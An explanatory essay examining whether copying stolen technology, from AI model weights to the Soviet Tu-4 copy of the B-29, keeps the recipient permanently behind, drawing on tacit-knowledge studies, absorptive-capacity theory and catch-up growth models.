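# Whether Relying on Stolen Technology Locks the Recipient into Following

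## What it means to be locked into following

States and companies have long tried to acquire new technology faster by taking it from whoever built it first. The recipient, the state or firm that obtains the technology by theft, seizure or unlicensed copying, has the product without the experience of making it. The originator, which developed the technology, keeps that experience and goes on to the next product. Historians of arms and industry, economists and, more recently, people who work on AI policy have asked whether this can keep the recipient behind permanently.

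Suppose a rival obtains the weights of a leading AI model and has the model running the next day. What does the rival have a year later?

The weights are the numbers in a trained model that determine its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a modern model is a network of simple processing units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time when the model makes mistakes on examples. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how developers could protect weights from theft. It concluded that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the plan of the network), which the thief might work out from the weights themselves, and enough computing power (compute) to run the model. Even so, "the next day" is optimistic. In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen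 AI model weights be without knowing ...*, one contributor guessed that a thief with only the bare list of numbers might need many person-months or more, depending on how novel the architecture was. Others thought that anyone able to take the weights could also take part of the code.

Developers make a model in stages. They first collect and clean a very large amount of text and other data. In pre-training, they train a base model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives the model a broad store of information. In post-training, they train the base model further on selected examples, reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones, test it, and repeat until it meets their specification. Post-training takes less compute than pre-training but a lot of human labour.

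The training pipeline is everything developers use to build a model: data, code, settings, test methods, hardware and routines. Most leading companies disclose little of theirs. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete one with *Olmo 3*, including the data, training code, test suites, logs and intermediate versions of models with up to 32 billion weights. On a cluster of 1,024 chips, their large reasoning model took about 56 days to go from the start of training to evaluation. About 47 of those days went to pre-training and the stages that extend it, and 9 to post-training, where the team ran each stage several times with different settings. They put the cost at $2.75 million. They note that the 56 days mostly reflect applying their best recipe and leave out the research ideas that could have made the work much longer. That research comes from a developer's research culture,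 meaning its people, its habits and its record of failed and successful experiments. A thief who takes only the final weights has neither the pipeline nor the culture.

### Three claims that people run together

A recipient of stolen model weights can match the originator on the day of the theft, but to keep up afterwards it needs the means of making the next model. According to *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, an adversary who steals the weights matches the originator's decades of work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects a thief to learn little about research from them, since they reveal the architecture "but not much else". This is compatible with the other two claims because it concerns the recipient's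 ability to keep up later.

About the period after the theft, people make three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the recipient stays behind while it only copies, which follows almost from arithmetic alone. Suppose the recipient steals a model every year, each time two months after the originator first used it. The age of its best model climbs from two months to fourteen, then drops back to two with the next theft. A recipient that takes something *d* months old every *P* months is always between *d* and *d + P* months behind. It therefore has follower status, meaning that at any time it has only what the originator had some time earlier. The same holds for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation needs an existing teacher model and so cannot directly advance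 the state of the art, though it can speed up the spread of capabilities.

This copy-only claim would be false if a pure copier pulled ahead. That could happen if the originator stopped, or if the recipient copied from several originators and combined what no single one of them had, although combining is already a kind of original work. The claim doesn't imply that the recipient must remain a follower, because the recipient may stop copying at any time.

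Lock-in here means follower status that lasts because of the copying itself, and only the damage claim fits that definition. It holds that copying harms the recipient's own research. On this account, managers move engineers from the recipient's own designs to the foreign one, cancel projects that look inferior next to it, and get used to waiting for the next sample. Evidence for the claim would be a recipient whose research compared well with that of its peers before the theft and fell behind afterwards, ideally with records of the people and money that the copying drew away. A recipient whose own research held steady or improved while it copied would be evidence against it.

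Most recipients, however, copy because they are already behind, so their being behind later is weak evidence that copying held them back. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported leaked remarks from July 2026 in which Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could supply 16,000. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that the American developer Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in the previous year as two Chinese rivals, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined. A laboratory that short of compute would probably trail even if it had never copied anything.

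Another claim is that the recipient can never overtake. One clear case of a former copier taking the lead in the same technology would refute the general claim. Since no number of years in second place could prove it, anyone who defends it ought to specify a time period. They also need to explain why the recipient could not recover from whatever harm the copying did. AI may be an exception with no close parallel in older technologies, because the stolen product may itself do research. Banerjee imagines the theft of an unreleased model that speeds up AI research fivefold, which would make it much easier for a lagging country to leap ahead.

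A fourth position is often mistaken for one of these. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. The paper disputes what its abstract calls the "advantage of backwardness", the idea that less developed states close the gap fairly easily by free riding on the leaders' research. Gady (2019) interviewed the two scholars in *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority* and summarised them as saying that China could not "steal" itself to the top. The claim that theft helps too little does not establish lock-in, because the recipient could still be no worse off than if it had stolen nothing, apart from the wasted effort.

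### What a thief can take

A thief can take a finished product, the documents that describe how to make it, or the people who know how. For an aircraft or a computer, these are the machine itself, its drawings and specifications, and its engineers. For an AI model, they are the weights, the code and records, and the researchers.

Stolen weights differ from a captured machine in a way that matters for lock-in. An air force that captures one bomber must reverse engineer it to get a second, which means taking it apart, working out how its makers built it, and learning to produce every part. It may learn a good deal on the way. A thief of weights can duplicate the file exactly without learning anything, so the recipient starts closer to the originator than the copier of a bomber did, but with less practice.

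Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, describe an AI developer's methods as held in code, documentation, messages and the heads of researchers. Some of these methods can pass to an outsider through a brief conversation or an observed screen. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance, a roughly threefold saving each year. On that trend, a recipient that trained its own successor model with methods a year out of date would need about three times the originator's compute for the same result.

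Tacit knowledge, which people hold through practice and documents fail to capture, is the usual reason for thinking that drawings alone are not enough. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips. They are hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience held by teams of engineers. He adds that companies are now recording such experience digitally so that AI agents can use it. If he is right, hackers are becoming able to copy some of the knowledge that only people could once carry away.

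### What counts as stolen

The originator objects in every case of "stolen" technology, but the recipients start with different amounts of know-how. A state that interns a foreign aircraft after it lands on its territory has a finished example but nobody to ask about it. A firm that breaches a licence may already have drawings, tooling and training from the originator's own staff. Spies may bring out documents, or recruit someone who understands them. Hackers can take files of any kind, but they don't get anyone to explain them. A theory that predicts lock-in for the interned aircraft therefore need not predict it for the breached licence.

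The literature does not always separate theft from other ways of acquiring technology. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), on the Chinese military, groups reverse engineering, the purchase of foreign systems and intellectual property theft together as adoption. Testimony from 2014 in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* credited better Chinese weapons to improved manufacturing and to foreign technology obtained through both commerce and espionage. Toner (2026), however, in testimony to a US Senate committee, distinguished distillation from cyber intrusion and from insiders, and warned against assuming that Chinese advances in AI rest solely on theft, because Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative".

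Whether distillation counts as theft is disputed. Transformer reported that senior Trump officials described it as stealing, but Lohn points out that three American statutes might apply and it is uncertain whether any of them prohibits it. Legality matters less here than what the recipient ends up with. A distiller has its own model that imitates another's answers, while a thief of weights has the original. A developer that downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights its maker has published, is a useful stand-in for the thief because it has the same kind of file. The developer may also have a technical paper and public tools, which a thief might lack.

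### How to measure the lag

Lag is the time between the originator's first use of a capability and the recipient's. "Use" can mean that one example works, that factories mass-produce the product, or that the product performs reliably in service, and the choice among these can reverse the conclusion about whether the recipient is locked into following.

According to the CIA's *Longer Leadtimes*, an analysis of Soviet problems with Western technology, a Soviet user could probably save time by importing a product instead of waiting for a domestic one. Yet the technology might spread through the economy faster if Soviet industry developed it at home, because the Soviets seldom began the research needed to build imported technology into their own equipment until the import had run in a prototype factory. In an invented example, the originator has a machine working in year 0 and in mass production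 in year 3. One recipient takes a foreign example, has it working in year 2, and reaches mass production in year 12. Another designs its own, which works in year 5 and goes into mass production in year 9. The recipient that took the foreign machine is two years behind the originator at first use but nine years behind at mass production, while the one that designed its own goes from five years behind to six.

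A copied fighter passes the test of first use once it has flown, but its quality in service may still be poor. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) noted that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, and listed engines among the technologies in which China still lagged.

Analysts mostly measure lag between AI models with test scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open-weight model's lag as the time since any proprietary model first reached the same score. In June 2026, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that score. By then the best proprietary model had scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not measure how long the makers of GLM-5.2 would need to reach 60. Similarly, the thief in the earlier example obtained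 its model two months after the originator, and that lag stays fixed while the thief's distance from the newest model grows every month.

Releases also come in steps, so a laggard's score usually falls between those of two leading models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that comparing it with the next model above or below makes the gap look too long or too short, and prefers to fit smooth lines through both series, though the result then depends on how one fits them. The gap also varies with the subject of the test. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general index, while its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap varies over time as well. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones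 by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

These scores correspond to first use. The AI counterpart of mass production is having enough compute to serve many users, which test scores don't measure. Quality in service is even harder to judge from scores, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful a model will be in practice.

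### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain how copying would harm or help research, and under what conditions, but it cannot establish the size of the effect. Case histories, such as those of the Soviet Tu-4 bomber, the Soviet-bloc clones of IBM computers and the Chinese copies of foreign fighters, show how this happened in practice, including which design a ministry cancelled and when the factories began production. But nobody can rerun the history without the theft, and writers pick cases that are already famous. Statistical studies compare many firms or industries, so they come closer to estimating the effect of copying. However, they depend on whatever records of secret activity survive, and an average over many industries may not hold for the most complex ones.

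Experiments on AI models allow controlled comparisons that historians can't make. A researcher can train two models alike except that one starts from another developer's weights, and measure the difference. This shows the value of the weights, but not what happens to an organisation whose staff come to rely on them. The nearest evidence on that comes from developers who build on other people's open-weight models. They are real organisations facing real competition, but they also hire, read papers and distil, so their success has several possible causes. Transformer made this point about Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model of 2026, saying that nobody outside knows how much of its ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

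Expert forecasts cover the theft of a model that can do AI research itself, the case with the least evidence to observe. These forecasts rest on judgement, and two forecasters may disagree simply because they made different assumptions about what the thief already had.

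## Theories of copying, learning and catching up

A recipient that only copies stays behind, but the gap need not grow. Suppose the originator releases a new generation of its product every 6 months. The recipient steals each generation 2 months after release, then needs 3 months to absorb it, that is, to get it working. The recipient is therefore one generation behind for the first 5 months after each release and level for the last month before the next.

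If absorption takes 6 months, the lag is 8 months, which is longer than the interval between releases, so the recipient never catches up. It is two generations behind for the first 2 months after each release and one behind for the other 4. In general, a recipient that steals each release after *d* months and absorbs it in *a* months, with a new release every *T* months, is on average (*d* + *a*)/*T* generations behind. This average is 0.83 in the first case and 1.33 in the second, and it does not grow with repeated theft.

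The lag grows only if something else changes. Products may become harder to absorb, better security may delay the theft, or the originator may speed up. If the originator released a new generation every 2 months, the same 5-month lag would put the recipient two or three generations behind, which is one reason forecasters pay attention to AI that speeds up research.

The recipient may also do research of its own. Suppose it steals once, starts 5 months behind, and develops later generations itself at a pace *r*, where *r* = 1 is the originator's pace. Each month it gains *r* − 1 months on the originator, so if *r* > 1 it catches up after 5/(*r* − 1) months, or 10 months at 1.5 times the originator's pace. At an equal pace it stays 5 months behind, and at a slower pace the lag grows. Theft changes the recipient's starting point, but it doesn't change the recipient's pace unless it also teaches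 the recipient something about research or draws people and money away from research.

Most theories of copying amount to claims about the absorption time or the pace.

### Knowledge that documents leave out

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), and he gave the example of recognizing a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. The argument about stolen technology adds the assumptions that making the product takes tacit knowledge and that a thief cannot recover this knowledge from the product or the drawings. If both assumptions hold, absorbing the technology is slow and may fail.

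In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got much beyond half of that. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and of the five North American laboratories from which the method had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed, and they gave up without being able to explain why. Someone who had already built a TEA laser could put together the simpler type in a few days.

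Often the people who had the knowledge did not know which part of it mattered. One laboratory handed over the equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and left the impression that they needed very precise machining, which another laboratory then found impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins said that someone who has only the circuit diagram naturally puts the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had been to another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

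Collins conceded that a new, experimental field suited his thesis unusually well, because few of the scientists had learned the relevant skills in training. Some of the missing knowledge was also not tacit. Some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and Collins judged that the early articles served mainly to claim priority. A spy who copied the laboratory's notebooks would get round that kind of secrecy, so the study probably overstates how much a thief would lack. It is still good evidence that a drawing, or even an apparently exact copy, can fall short.

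The laser case is poor evidence for lock-in. The most advanced British laboratory, which Collins called Grimbledon, was at most six months behind the Canadians with the second, more complicated type of laser. It went on to perfect its own distinctive design, and know-how began to flow back across the Atlantic.

The delay can be much longer. In 1999, Western laboratories first repeated Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses, some 20 years after the Russians made them. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed at least part of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

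MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the argument to a technology that states badly want to copy. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would have to reinvent the bomb to some degree. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie makes the argument by contrasting tacit skill with explicit knowledge, which people can write down. Copying a book is far easier than writing it, but re-creating tacit skill need not, in principle, be easier than creating it the first time.

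Part of their evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer programs of up to a million lines had not removed the need for judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. The designers had an interest in saying that judgement was still needed, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie acknowledges this, but reports that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either.

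The other part of the evidence comes from countries that tried to build the bomb later. Both the Soviet Union and Britain set out to copy the American plutonium bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had. Britain should have had the easier task, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the original was designed. They wrote a manual from memory in the hope of skipping most of the work, but it still took five years. They did not know how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium, and they never found a way to cast the explosive charges in exactly the right shape, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. American officials have said that Pakistan received a detailed Chinese design and still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and relevant software on the open market but had no bomb by 1991, partly because an Israeli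 air raid had destroyed a reactor and partly because it lacked skilled people.

MacKenzie and Spinardi do not claim that these durations measure the difficulty of design, because each country also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, with different resources and urgency. The step from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb fits their thesis badly. The United States took seven years between its first tests of the two, compared with three for China, four for the Soviet Union, five for Britain and eight for France. The designers they interviewed were also more confident that written knowledge was enough for this second step than for the first.

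Latecomers also know that the technology is possible. The Americans had pursued several materials and designs at once, and the Soviet team could concentrate on one of each because the Americans had shown that it worked. Epoch AI describes the same effect in AI and compares it to the first four-minute mile. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

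Tacit knowledge is a reason to expect absorption to take a long time, but it does not explain why a recipient would remain behind after absorbing the product. A team that has had to reinvent half of a bomb has acquired much of the skill it lacked. Missing skill is more likely to lock a recipient in when copying requires little reinvention, as with stolen AI weights, which the thief can run without learning how to train a model.

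### The ability to learn from others

Outside knowledge is useful only to somebody who already knows something related to it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) built a theory of the firm on this premise in *Absorptive Capacity*. In their account, a firm's own research produces new knowledge and also builds absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, understand it and use it. A firm that closes its laboratory to rely on other firms' discoveries gradually loses the ability to use them.

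They call the extreme case "lockout", which is close to lock-in. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to use new knowledge from that field, however valuable. This is because learning is cumulative, so each year without research makes the next year's learning more expensive. A firm that knows little about a field also cannot tell which developments matter, so it sees no reason to start investing again. Hiring experts does not quickly solve the problem, because much of the necessary knowledge is about the firm's own routines and products, and about which employees know what.

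Lockout can also make a copier's lag grow. Suppose that a recipient closes its laboratories and then takes 3 months to absorb the first stolen generation, 4 for the second and 5 for the third. If its spies take 2 months to steal each generation, its total lag grows from 5 months to 6 and then 7.

However, the theory predicts lockout only if the recipient stops doing research, and copying alone does not cause that. A recipient that continues its own research while copying avoids lockout, and may copy better as a result. The originator could also be locked out of a new field that it had neglected.

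Cohen and Levinthal tested indirectly whether firms do research partly in order to learn. If they do, their research spending should respond more strongly to useful outside knowledge where that knowledge is hard to absorb. They combined a survey of research managers with American data on the research spending of 1,719 business units from 1975 to 1977. Spending rose more with the relevance of basic sciences such as physics, whose findings firms must work to adapt, than with the relevance of applied sciences, which are closer to what firms need. This supports the claim that firms invest in order to learn, but it does not show that firms that stopped investing were unable to return. The data also cover ordinary commercial learning and do not record theft separately.

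One result of their model bears on stolen AI weights. The easier outside knowledge is to use, the less a firm's own research adds to its ability to use it, and if no expertise were needed, the research would add nothing. Running a stolen model takes little expertise, since the recipient mainly needs suitable hardware and software, but building the next model takes a great deal. A recipient that does only the research needed to run the stolen model would therefore do too little to build the next one. Whether real developers are this short-sighted is an empirical question.

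### Research that copying displaces

The claim that copying damages the recipient's own research assumes that the two compete for the same engineers and money, and that managers choose to cut the research. Economists who studied East German industrial espionage found signs of this.

Theft can delay catching up if copying takes too many researchers away from the recipient's own work. A recipient that is 15 months behind and does research at 1.2 times the originator's pace would catch up in 75 months without theft. If theft cuts its lag to 5 months and its pace holds, it would need only 25 months. If copying instead slows its pace to 1.05 times the originator's, it would need 100 months, longer than if it had stolen nothing. The break-even pace is about 1.07, so in this example theft delays catching up only if copying removes more than about two-thirds of the recipient's advantage in pace.

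If the recipient is slower than the originator, the damage from copying takes longer to appear. Suppose copying lowers the recipient's pace from 0.9 to 0.7. It never catches up in either case, but for the first 50 months it is closer to the originator than it would have been without the theft. After that, it is further behind than it would have been. Someone who examined only the first four years would conclude that copying had helped.

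The recipient can also steal again, which brings its lag back to 5 months whatever the state of its laboratories. Displacement can therefore stay hidden for as long as the supply of stolen technology lasts, and matters most when it ends. China's nuclear programme lost a similar supply, though of aid rather than stolen technology. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb in 1957, broke the promise, and withdrew its experts in 1960. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964, as MacKenzie relates, and a hydrogen bomb three years later. It could fall back on its own very large programme, which eventually involved several hundred thousand people. A recipient that had let its programme wither would have had a harder time.

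The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that copying crowds out research. Cohen and Levinthal examined four industries separately and found that in two of them, chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more of their rivals' knowledge leaked out. The result fell just short of significance under one of their statistical methods. The ability to learn was more valuable when there was more to learn from rivals. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They had plenty of chances to copy published methods but still needed to run their own experiments.

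### Commitment to a borrowed design

A recipient that copies a design also adopts the tools, training and suppliers that suit it. Cohen and Levinthal cite the organisation theorists Levitt and March on the "competency trap", in which an organisation does well enough with an inferior procedure that it keeps using it and never gains enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile. They add that practice at one kind of work can narrow the range of a firm's knowledge, which the firm needs to create something new. By this argument, each generation of technology that the recipient copies makes it harder for the recipient to develop its own.

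Committing to a copied design does harm only if that design is a bad foundation for what comes next. If the originator builds its next product on the same foundation, the recipient already has tools that fit the next design it steals, and the commitment saves time. The commitment is risky if the originator changes direction or if the recipient's needs were different all along.

The British bomb shows that copiers can depart from a design when they have a reason to. The team was reluctant to give up something that had already worked, but the British thought it unsafe to take off with a fully assembled bomb and feared that assembling the American design in flight might set off a chain reaction. In 1950 the project's leader therefore decided to change the central part of the weapon. The following year the team added a gap inside it, which compressed the core harder but made the bomb more sensitive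 to flaws in the explosive. The result was a different bomb, which required new calculations and tests that only a team with its own physicists could have done.

The architecture of a stolen model may bind an AI developer in a similar way, because the developer's software and chips have to fit it. This probably lasts only until the next full training run, when the developer can choose a different architecture if it has the compute and the know-how.

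### The advantages of coming second

Economists have also given reasons why the follower should gain on the leader. In the 1952 essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that a late industrialiser can draw on a backlog of techniques that others paid to develop. It can build the newest and largest plants from the start, and the further behind it is, the faster it can grow once industrialisation begins. He assumed that the country could find some way to organise the capital and skill it lacked, as the big banks did in Germany and the state did in Russia.

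In the model, a country that is far behind can advance faster than the originator for a time, because borrowing is quicker than inventing. This advantage shrinks as the country catches up and has less left to borrow. The model therefore explains how a country can approach the leader quickly, but not how it can overtake it. The argument also depends on how easily techniques can be transferred. Tacit knowledge is hard to transfer, which weakens the argument, and Gilli and Gilli object that modern weapons have become too complex to imitate cheaply.

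Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon's *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993) explains how a follower might take the lead. In their model, the leading country has long experience with an established technology and pays high wages. A new technology appears that will in time be more productive, but at first it is no better than the old one is for the experienced leader, so the leader has no reason to switch. The follower, which has little experience with the old technology and pays lower wages, adopts the new one, gets better at it, and eventually overtakes the leader.

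A follower can overtake the leader through a new technology only if several conditions hold at once. The wage gap must be wide enough for the follower to compete while it is still learning. The new technology must look unattractive to the leader at first but have more room to improve than the old one. Experience with the old technology must be of little use in the new one, because otherwise the leader would adopt the new technology first. The leader must also be unable to copy the follower quickly once the new technology proves better.

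Theft fits awkwardly into the leapfrogging model, in which the follower overtakes by adopting what the leader neglects, because a thief takes what the leader already uses. Stolen technology may help a follower earn money or train engineers while it waits for a chance to leapfrog. But if copying commits the follower to the originator's methods, the follower loses the freedom from old experience that makes leapfrogging possible. The competency trap and the leapfrogging model describe the same mechanism, and differ in whether the follower or the leader has invested in the old way.

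AI meets only some of these conditions. Epoch AI points out that developers with little compute have reason to gamble on unusual methods that save it, while a failed experiment in a very large training run costs a leading developer far more. It also observes that many of the most notable advances came from developers with a lot of compute. One was the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which brings larger savings at larger scale. Leading developers also read smaller developers' papers and can adopt what works. Epoch AI therefore expects most ways of saving compute to help both sides, with distillation the most likely to favor developers with little compute. It thinks a developer has a chance of overtaking the leaders only through its own innovation, although copying others' advances could put it in a better position to try.

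Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006), in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, argue that a country's best strategy depends on how far it is from the technological frontier. A country far behind does best to invest heavily and imitate, using the managers and firms it already has. A country close to the frontier has less left to imitate, so it must innovate, which requires picking better managers and letting weak firms fail.

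A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, illustrates the switch. Let *x* be the country's productivity as a share of the frontier's, and let the frontier grow by 4 per cent each period. The country's share in the next period is (*m* + *n**x*)/1.04, where *m* is its gain from imitating the frontier and *n* measures how well it builds on its own knowledge. Under an imitation strategy, *m* is 0.22 and *n* is 0.78; under an innovation strategy, *m* is 0.10 and *n* is 0.94.

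| Share of frontier productivity now | Next period, imitating | Next period, innovating |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 51.2% | 45.8% |
| 75% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| 80% | 81.2% | 81.9% |

Imitation is better below 75 per cent, and innovation is better above it. A country that keeps imitating settles at about 85 per cent, while one that switches to innovation slowly closes the rest of the gap. The permanent imitator is locked in by the strictest definition because copying keeps it behind, even though copying was the right choice at first.

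In this model, an economy avoids the trap by changing strategy in time, and gets stuck when something prevents the change. Acemoglu and his colleagues point to the firms and managers who grew rich under the old strategy and use their influence to keep it. Lock-in therefore depends on institutions, and two recipients with the same stolen technology could fare quite differently. The theory concerns whole economies and gives no measure of how strong such interests would be in a weapons ministry or a single AI developer.

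In the model, theft would mainly raise *m*, because spies supply things that an open market does not. If *m* under imitation rises from 0.22 to 0.25, the country that never switches settles at about 96 per cent instead of 85, and innovation becomes the better strategy at about 94 per cent instead of 75. A recipient with good spies therefore has reason to copy for longer, and is closer to the frontier while it does so.

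## Soviet copies of the B-29, the V-2 and the plutonium bomb

Between 1945 and 1949 the Soviet Union copied an American bomber, a German missile and an American atomic bomb. If copying damages a recipient's own research, the damage should show in what Soviet designers built next.

### The bomber

In *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009), Walter Boyne, a former director of the US National Air and Space Museum, writes that the Soviet Union led the world in large bombers in the 1930s. During the war its factories turned to smaller aircraft, and by 1944 it had nothing like the American B-29 Superfortress, which had pressurised cabins and remotely aimed guns guided by analogue computers. Washington refused Soviet requests for B-29s. In the second half of 1944, after raids on Japanese targets, three B-29s landed near Vladivostok and a fourth crashed on Soviet territory. The Soviet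 Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it could lawfully intern the aircraft, and it never gave them back.

Andrei Tupolev's design bureau already had its own heavy bomber, the "64", on paper. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), by August 1944 the bureau had a design that would carry 4 tonnes of bombs over 6,500 km. The copied B-29 later managed 5,400 km with 3 tonnes. But the 64 was behind schedule and, according to Boyne, lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. *An American in Moscow*, from Ingenium, which runs Canada's national science museums, says the Soviet bomber force did not expect a long-range bomber of its own in service before the early 1950s. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Tupolev to drop the 64 and copy the B-29 within two years.

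Soviet engineers took one B-29 apart, kept a second whole for reference, and flew the third to gather data and train crews. They weighed, measured, photographed and described every part and analysed its material. Draftsmen then redrew each part in metric units, and one of some 900 factories and institutes had to learn to make it. Plastics, lubricants and the computers that aimed the guns caused the most difficulty. People on the project worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

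Soviet mills rolled aluminium only in metric sizes, so they could not exactly match the B-29's sheet, which was measured in fractions of an inch. A 1/16-inch sheet, for example, is 1.59 mm thick. For each part, engineers had to decide whether a slightly thinner sheet was strong enough or a thicker one was worth the extra weight. They also lowered the official Soviet strength margins, which saved them further redesign. The copy came within 1 per cent of its target weight.

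Instead of copying the B-29's engine, Tupolev used a Soviet one, the ASh-73TK, which itself had American ancestry. Soviet factories had for years made engines under licence from Wright, which also made the B-29's engines, and Ingenium notes that the ASh-73TK's cylinders resembled those of a licensed Wright engine. The designers also replaced the American machine guns with 23 mm cannon.

The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, left the factory on 28 February 1947 and first flew on 19 May, not quite two years after Stalin's order. The B-29 had first flown in September 1942, four years and eight months earlier. The lag in service was five years, from the B-29's first combat mission in June 1944 to the Tu-4 becoming fully operational in mid-1949. Soviet factories built 847 Tu-4s by the usual count, although Ingenium puts the total nearer 1,000.

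### Stories about the copy

Several popular stories portray the Soviet engineers as copying what they did not understand. Hackaday's *Stolen Tech* (2016) repeats the best known, in which Tupolev's team copied the interior paint scheme and even a repair patch from the aircraft it had dismantled. Neither Boyne's long description of the dismantling nor CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, a report on the National Air and Space Museum's twelve-year investigation with Russian historians, mentions a patch. The story also fits badly with the fact that the engineers recalculated the thickness of each sheet.

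Tupolev's engineers were under pressure to copy the B-29 exactly. Leonid Kerber, Tupolev's deputy, recalled that they needed a senior general's permission to use Soviet parachutes. Some suppliers wanted to substitute their own products, a few of which were better than the American ones. Tupolev refused, according to Boyne, because a change in one part could force changes in others and because Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, might have treated even a harmless change as treason.

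First Aero Squadron's *USSR Stole our Famous Super Fortress and Called it the TU-4* (2016) dwells on the difficulty of copying the B-29's giant engine, which the Soviets never had to do. Mike's Research's *Soviet Tupolev Tu-4 Bomber* (2023), like many other accounts, gives the number of drawings as 105,000, which is probably wrong too. The museum's investigators, who had newly declassified documents, counted about 105,000 parts and 40,000 drawings.

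At the Moscow air show of 3 August 1947, Western observers saw three bombers, which they hoped were the interned B-29s, and then a fourth aircraft. According to both Boyne and Ingenium, the fourth was the Tu-70, an airliner that combined a new fuselage designed by the bureau with the wings and tail of the dismantled B-29. In the popular version of the story, it was another Tu-4. The Tu-70 had first flown in November 1946, six months before the first Tu-4, so the bureau was doing its own design work while it copied the B-29.

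### What Tupolev built next

Boyne thinks the Tu-4 was most useful for what the Soviets learned from building it. He says it brought Soviet aviation into the modern age, "from its design bureaus to its most insignificant parts supplier". Thousands of workers learned new skills, and chemists and electrical engineers had to make materials and instruments that nobody in the country had made before. He also credits the project with developing a way to manage many suppliers, which the Soviet space programme later adapted. If he is right, the benefit came from remaking every part, which a thief of AI weights skips. But his evidence is a list of what the factories learned, and he doesn't estimate how much of it they would have learned by building the 64 instead.

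On a less favourable reading, copying the B-29 set Tupolev's bureau back at least two years and gave the air force a piston-engined bomber just as jet fighters arrived. In October 1951, Soviet-built MiG-15 jets shot down so many B-29s over Korea that the Americans stopped flying the bombers by day. The Tu-4 would have been as vulnerable to American jets, and it could reach most American industry only on a one-way flight. But Tupolev's own design, the 64, would also have had piston engines and would probably have arrived later, and the Americans were still flying B-29s.

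The bureau's next two bombers are better evidence of harm. The Tu-80 of 1949 was an improved Tu-4, and the Tu-85 of 1951 was a much larger aircraft along the same lines. Both had piston engines, and neither went into production. The bureau kept working for several years on an American layout that Boeing, the B-29's maker, was already moving away from. Boeing had flown a swept-wing jet bomber, the B-47, in December 1947.

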